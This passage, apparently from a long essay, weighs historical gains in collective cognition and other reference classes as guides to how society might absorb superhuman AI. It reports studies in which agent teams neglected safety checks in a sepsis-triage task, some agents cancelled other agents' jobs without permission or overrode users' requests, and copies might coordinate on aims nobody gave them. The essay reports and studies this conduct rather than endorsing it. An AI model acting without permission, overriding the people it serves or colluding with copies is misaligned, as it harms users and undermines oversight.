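error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose one kitchen scale always reads two grams too high, and another is equally likely to read two grams too high or too low. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first scale's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

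Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but substantially less consistent.

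As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

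They also reported an earlier survey of 15 people, in which some participants ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. In every category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings are a few people's impressions.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their result only partly supports this. Varied actions do not imply varied aims, since a chess player may open differently in every game and still want to win all of them. The tasks also had right answers that the models had been trained to find. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a system on a badly specified goal, bias will come to dominate its errors as it becomes more capable.

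The findings of *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, because a model may choose consistently when it answers with one letter and still lose track of its goal over hundreds of steps. But models have since become much better at keeping to a goal, as the best can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

### Teams of copies

A team can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business and software tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well, because agents working on small parts of a problem overlooked the rules for the whole.

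To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

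The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a model alone, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

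Teams seem to have scored lower on the sepsis task mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group assume that somebody else will act. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but the gap shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. A Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had to quote evidence, but it was first given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation fit the news task less well.

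Group chats and reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer responsibility and authority for the whole system's safety.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. In 77 scenarios, users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent, which could message the other agents. The table gives results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

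| What users shared | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents often failed to read a message before placing the order. In most of these runs, at least one agent also overrode the request, for example by removing a dish somebody had asked for.

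Larger groups found it harder to organise themselves. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so.

Again, simple changes helped a lot. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the clinic score for separate Opus 5 agents to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent for one agent without those instructions. Groups of four and eight Claude agents with a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first used the computing budget better than a single agent.

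Agents running on the same model worked against one another when they served different users. This is the most relevant finding for joint action, and it is mild evidence that the agents' assigned roles matter more than their common origin. But neither *Aligning AI Teams* nor *Worse Together* tested whether copies share a long-term aim of their own. The agents were doing jobs that people had given them, and had nothing obvious to gain as a group by abandoning those jobs.

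Similar behaviour can also cause harm when agents share no goal. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which agents based on one model reacted to the same traffic warning in the same way and made their journeys worse, while people's choices were more varied.

### Keeping the peace by law

In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson wrote that comparable power kept past conflicts between generations manageable, but people could not count on that if AI became vastly more capable than they are. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that even then, a law both sides accept would matter more than shared values. He compares living among such robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mainly about whether the locals respect property rights, and much less about what the locals enjoy or believe.

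This argument works best if AI systems have conflicting aims, because they would then depend on contracts and courts themselves. Copies that agreed on everything would have much less use for them, so shared goals could remove one of the protections Hanson relies on, even if the copies were not particularly hostile to people.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law currently pushes people and AI systems towards conflict, because AI systems cannot own anything. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. An attacker gets 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack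 and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the basic rights that companies have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. If trade then made peace valuable enough, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. AI systems would have a stake in existing institutions, as new readers, graduates and immigrants did during past gains in collective human cognition.

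The proposal has a serious drawback. Grace thinks AI systems would gain power more slowly if their earnings went to their owners, so property would give them more to lose but also more resources to fight with. If AI became so capable that a successful attack was worth 10 to it, a peace worth 6 would no longer be enough to deter it.

Others would rather give AI good values than rely on its respect for the law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is true, but people would have to know what the AI wanted, and GPT-4o's hidden preferences suggest that asking an AI may not be enough to find out.

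Hanson is wary of trying to fix values in advance. In the text reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he coins the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would use detailed control to prevent unwanted changes in values. For this to work with AI, every team would have to choose good values, or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. He doubts this is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would require, though he accepts it as one of the options. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he says it would be far easier and safer to use contracts that pay younger generations for particular loyalties than to try to prove that all future systems will be benign.

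Giving every AI the same approved values would also make AI systems more coherent as a group. This would be very good if the values were right, but every AI would share any mistake in them. Checking the values once would not be enough, because they may drift. *Regulating Infinity* (Hanson, 2014) describes the standard frightening scenario as one AI that grows very quickly while its values move away from ones that had seemed friendly.

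### How coherence changes the comparison

If AI systems are diverse or incoherent, human history is a better guide to their behaviour. Rival systems could expose one another's plots, as employees and competing companies do now, and most would need some kind of law. They could still cause terrible accidents, and people could still gradually lose influence without any machine planning it. But governments have a lot of experience with powerful organisations that are badly coordinated and have different goals.

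If copies of an AI reliably act together, history is a worse guide. Every human organisation has had members who could disagree, leave or betray it, and even the most controlling states relied on officials who lied to their superiors. No past rise in collective cognition produced a large group of highly capable minds without such divisions.

The incoherence of today's AI teams offers little lasting protection, because companies want to remove it. A team that forgets to test its work is less useful to customers, and the remedies that worked best in these experiments were often as simple as appointing a leader or writing better instructions. Large numbers of AI agents can evidently pursue one aim when people organise them, since OpenAI's mathematicians have already directed 10,000 agents towards a single result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

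It is much less clear whether copies would organise themselves around an aim nobody gave them. Researchers could test this more directly by assigning copies to rival employers and offering them a reward if they all neglect their work. The reward would be something their model consistently ranks highly, such as keeping its present values. Copies that kept serving their separate employers would look more like the staff of competing companies. If the copies instead cooperated without anyone telling them to, rivalry between their employers would be a poor safeguard.

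## What the cases predict when weighed against rival comparisons

No past gain in collective cognition matches superhuman AI on speed, copying and goals. The gains also differ a great deal from one another.

| Gain | How fast did it come? | Who held it? | What did it disrupt? | How long did adjustment take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and literacy | Book output doubled every 24 years at first; literacy took centuries | Printers and the well-off, later most adults | The Catholic Church, and peace in much of Europe | 131 years from Luther's protest to the Peace of Westphalia |
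| Mass schooling | Seven months of schooling per decade | Each new generation | Some older workers' pay, perhaps politics in new states | About 40 years to renew a workforce |
| Population growth | Doubled in 35 years at its fastest | Families everywhere; research in fewer places | Little within societies | Centuries, and still under way |
| Rising IQ scores | 3 points a decade | Most of the population | Almost nothing | None that anyone noticed |
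| Soviet immigration to Israel | 12% more people in four years | The immigrants | Little that researchers could detect in natives' pay | Years |
| Soviet mathematicians in the US | About 300 people, mostly in a few years | The émigrés | Careers in the overlapping fields | Some Americans never regained their output |
| German Jewish chemists in the US | About a decade | The émigrés, then the researchers they attracted | Little, as far as patents show | Many years |

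Printing is the only case that societies clearly did not absorb smoothly, since it contributed to mass violence. Population growth would be another if we counted what happened when Europeans reached the Americas, but that fits better in a reference class of encounters between unequal societies.

In every case the new ability belonged to people, who grew old, needed an income and mostly lived under the same laws as their neighbours. The faster changes were not always the rougher ones. Israel took in its immigrants smoothly within four years, while printing spread over generations and still helped to split the Western Church. Trouble came where an institution depended on something staying scarce or fixed, such as the Church's authority over religious texts or the number of university posts in mathematics. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to consider which institutions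 AI would undermine as well as how fast it arrives.

### Four gains or one

Literacy, schooling, population and IQ scores rose together and helped cause one another. Cheap books made schools easier to run, and schooling probably raised IQ scores. Larger populations produced more inventions, which made countries rich enough to keep children in school.

This matters for how much a good record proves. Four independent gains, each with an even chance of going badly, would all go well only one time in sixteen. Now suppose that, with probability ρ, one shared condition such as a growing economy decides all four outcomes together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that all four go well is

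ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)/16

This comes to 28 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and 46 per cent if ρ is 0.9. Four successes would then be unremarkable even if the risk were high. Statisticians also express the loss as an effective number of cases, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is only 1.6 for four cases and a ρ of 0.5.

Merging related cases does not help optimists either. Schooling and IQ scores, two of the smoothest cases, are closely connected. If we count them as one, printing becomes one failure in three instead of one in four. The immigrant cases are more independent of the older gains, but they are much smaller.

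### What survivors can observe

A record can also look good because it omits the worst cases. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, used censuses of the 238 indigenous societies in Brazil that survived contact with outsiders. About 85 per cent of these populations had grown over the years on record. But colonisation had destroyed roughly three-quarters of the known societies, so only about one in five (0.25 × 0.85) both survived and grew.

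Researchers can make this correction because somebody was left to describe the societies that died out, but nobody would be left to describe a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that relying on the historical record therefore leads people to underestimate how likely such catastrophes are.

Their example is a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance of such an eruption in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the survivors will find an eruption in their past is

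P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent. Taking 9 per cent as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate implies. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, because frequent disasters would probably have left no survivors. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so a long record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

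He compares the problem to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. An angler who catches only large fish with it normally learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the existence of observers can be evidence about the risks they faced.

Thomas seems right that survival counts as evidence, but a short record provides little. If each of four independent gains had carried a one-in-two risk of extinction, humanity would have survived them all 6 per cent of the time. With a one-in-ten risk it would have survived 66 per cent of the time, and with one in a hundred, 96 per cent. Surviving four gains therefore makes a one-in-two risk look unlikely but barely helps distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a hundred. It helps even less because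 the actual gains depended on one another.

The selection effect also covers only the very worst outcomes. Wars and fallen governments leave plenty of witnesses, which is why we know how much harm followed printing. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards. They say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about dangers people create, however one corrects it.

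### Electricity, conquest and a new species

Literacy and schooling are only one possible reference class. The essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several, weighting each by its relevance, because any single class can mislead. A commenter adds that some averaging methods work badly because they assume exactly one model is correct. AI might well resemble a technology in some respects and a population of newcomers in others.

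Specialists disagree on how large a precedent to choose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked that spring how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be comparable to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24 per cent to a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11 per cent to an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Their answers had been slightly lower nine months earlier. The scale measures impact, not harm, so these figures are not probabilities of a bad outcome.

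**General-purpose technologies.** Steam, electricity and computers each changed many industries. This class predicts decades of slow adoption, large gains, job losses in particular trades, and people still in charge. Like literacy and schooling, these cases depend on one another, since steam engines drove early electric generators and computers run on electricity. There is also a selection problem, because people call a technology "general-purpose" only after it has succeeded. Most importantly, an electric motor has no aims, so the class is a poor guide to AI that pursues aims of its own, though a good one to AI that remains a tool.

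The comparison with contact between unequal societies predicts that the weaker side will usually lose land, control and often most of its people. Colonisation killed over 95 per cent of Brazil's indigenous population. Of the groups whose decline was recorded by census in the twentieth century, three in four shrank by more than 80 per cent. Most of the surviving groups began to grow again within a decade of peaceful contact.

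The main objection is that AI does not carry disease. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, attribute the collapse chiefly to unfamiliar diseases. They found 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, with measles, influenza and malaria causing three-quarters of the deaths. But *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a rival explanation, in which disease was one cause among several, alongside war, killings, falling birth rates and the loss of infrastructure. If that is closer to the truth, the comparison with AI is stronger, because a more powerful newcomer could bring some of the other causes without bringing disease.

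There are many contact cases, but they are far from independent, since the same few empires and diseases caused many of them. They also mostly involved very small societies. The median group in Brazil had 245 people at contact, and in simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, groups of more than 500 almost never died out within a century. The weaker side also did not always lose control. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan's government fell in the upheaval that followed, but the country stayed independent and industrialised.

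A rival comparison is the arrival of a more capable species. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, and most large animals now live where people allow them to. Some species have multiplied under human rule, but even chickens, which number in the billions, have no control over how they live. This comparison predicts that humanity would lose control and, at best, survive.

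The arrival of a more intelligent species is the reference class with the most alarming outcome, but it also has the least data. Many species suffered, but we should count this as roughly one case because humans were the only newcomer. Since we belong to the species that won, we would find at least one such victory in our past no matter how rarely cleverer newcomers succeed. Thomas's defence of historical records does not help much here because it needs a long series. The mechanism also differs from that of AI, since Neanderthals did not design or test humans and could not switch them off. The comparison seems best described as an analogy, and Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* uses AI as "a new intelligent species" as an example of one.

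### A forecast with invented weights

Similarity-based forecasting, which Lovallo and colleagues tested on films, can combine the four classes. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works, so the result is not an estimate of what AI will do.

Suppose the chance of smooth absorption was 80 per cent for gains in collective cognition, 90 per cent for general-purpose technologies, 10 per cent for unequal contact and zero for a more capable species. The basic similarity scores leave out speed, copying and goals. They are higher for the first two classes because people build AI within their own societies, whereas conquerors and new species came from outside. The next three columns each multiply the basic score by how well the class matches superhuman AI on one of those three features.

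| Class | Basic similarity | Speed | Copying | Goals | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in collective cognition | 0.8 | × 0.5 | × 0.1 | × 0.5 | 0.02 |
| General-purpose technologies | 0.8 | × 0.5 | × 0.1 | × 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Unequal contact | 0.2 | × 1 | × 0.1 | × 1 | 0.02 |
| More capable species | 0.1 | × 1 | × 0.1 | × 1 | 0.01 |

With the basic scores alone, the forecast is

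(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0) / 1.9 = 0.73

The other features change it as follows:

| Features counted | Forecast chance of smooth absorption |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Copying only | 73% |
| Speed only | 64% |
| Goals only | 58% |
| All three | 45% |

Of the three features, goals lower the forecast most, by 15 points on their own, compared with 9 for speed. The drop depends on the scores. A pessimist who raised the basic similarity of unequal contact from 0.2 to 0.8 would get a forecast of 28 per cent with all three features counted.

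Copying is important, but it has no effect in this example because the method counts only relative similarity and no past class contained minds that anyone could duplicate. One could give technology full marks for copying because factories make identical motors, which would raise the final forecast from 45 to 72 per cent, almost back to where it started. But no past case combined copying with goals, since motors have no goals and the newcomers that had them could not be copied. A weighted average of past outcomes therefore cannot represent that combination.

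The total of the similarity scores also falls from 1.9 to 0.06 once we count all three features, so every class is a poor match. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasts from reference classes often seem more specific than anyone's knowledge should allow, and the 45 per cent forecast is a good example.

The essay recommends combining several reference classes, then adjusting for what is known about the particular case. Its example is a diner who chooses a restaurant using reviews and a friend's advice, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. The reviews were sound, but the reviewers had not eaten the fruit. Minds that can be copied and have goals may require a similar adjustment, and estimating its size requires an argument about causes.

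### How forecasts about AI have fared

People have now made enough forecasts about AI for researchers to score some of them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, for a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the average probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI then achieved:

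| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result 2.3 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 per cent. The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology does not explain the low forecast. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

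The people who forecast best in the short run were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run views to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would.

Later forecasts made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, with the result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The computer-checked proof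 of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual result was 40.7. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low.

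All these errors concern the pace of AI progress, so they bear on how well a society absorbs it only indirectly, by making slow historical gains a worse match. In the invented forecast, halving the speed scores for collective cognition and technology would lower the final answer from 45 to 32 per cent. But a society might absorb progress well or badly at any speed, and benchmark scores do not measure how well it does so.

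Forecasts about social effects are fewer, and they have gone wrong in different ways. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 essay about the next five years. He had foreseen much of the technology, including AI agents that work for long periods. But he had also expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political camps. He thinks he was probably wrong about that, though he is unsure how much influence bots have. He had also slightly underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has admitted he was wrong to expect AI to replace radiologists.

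Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's abilities, but some of the best-known warnings about its social effects were too dramatic or too early. That is mildly encouraging about society's ability to absorb AI, because institutions and employers held up better than some informed people feared. But these are only a handful of examples, and they concern systems much weaker than superhuman AI. It may also be too early to judge, as it was with printing in 1510, when the alarm would also have seemed exaggerated.

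Better evidence will arrive slowly. The 2022 tournament included a question on the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, which the organisers cannot score until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that run to 2040. In it, experts expected the largest technology companies to keep hiring very few people with a year's experience or less, and some named AI as a reason.
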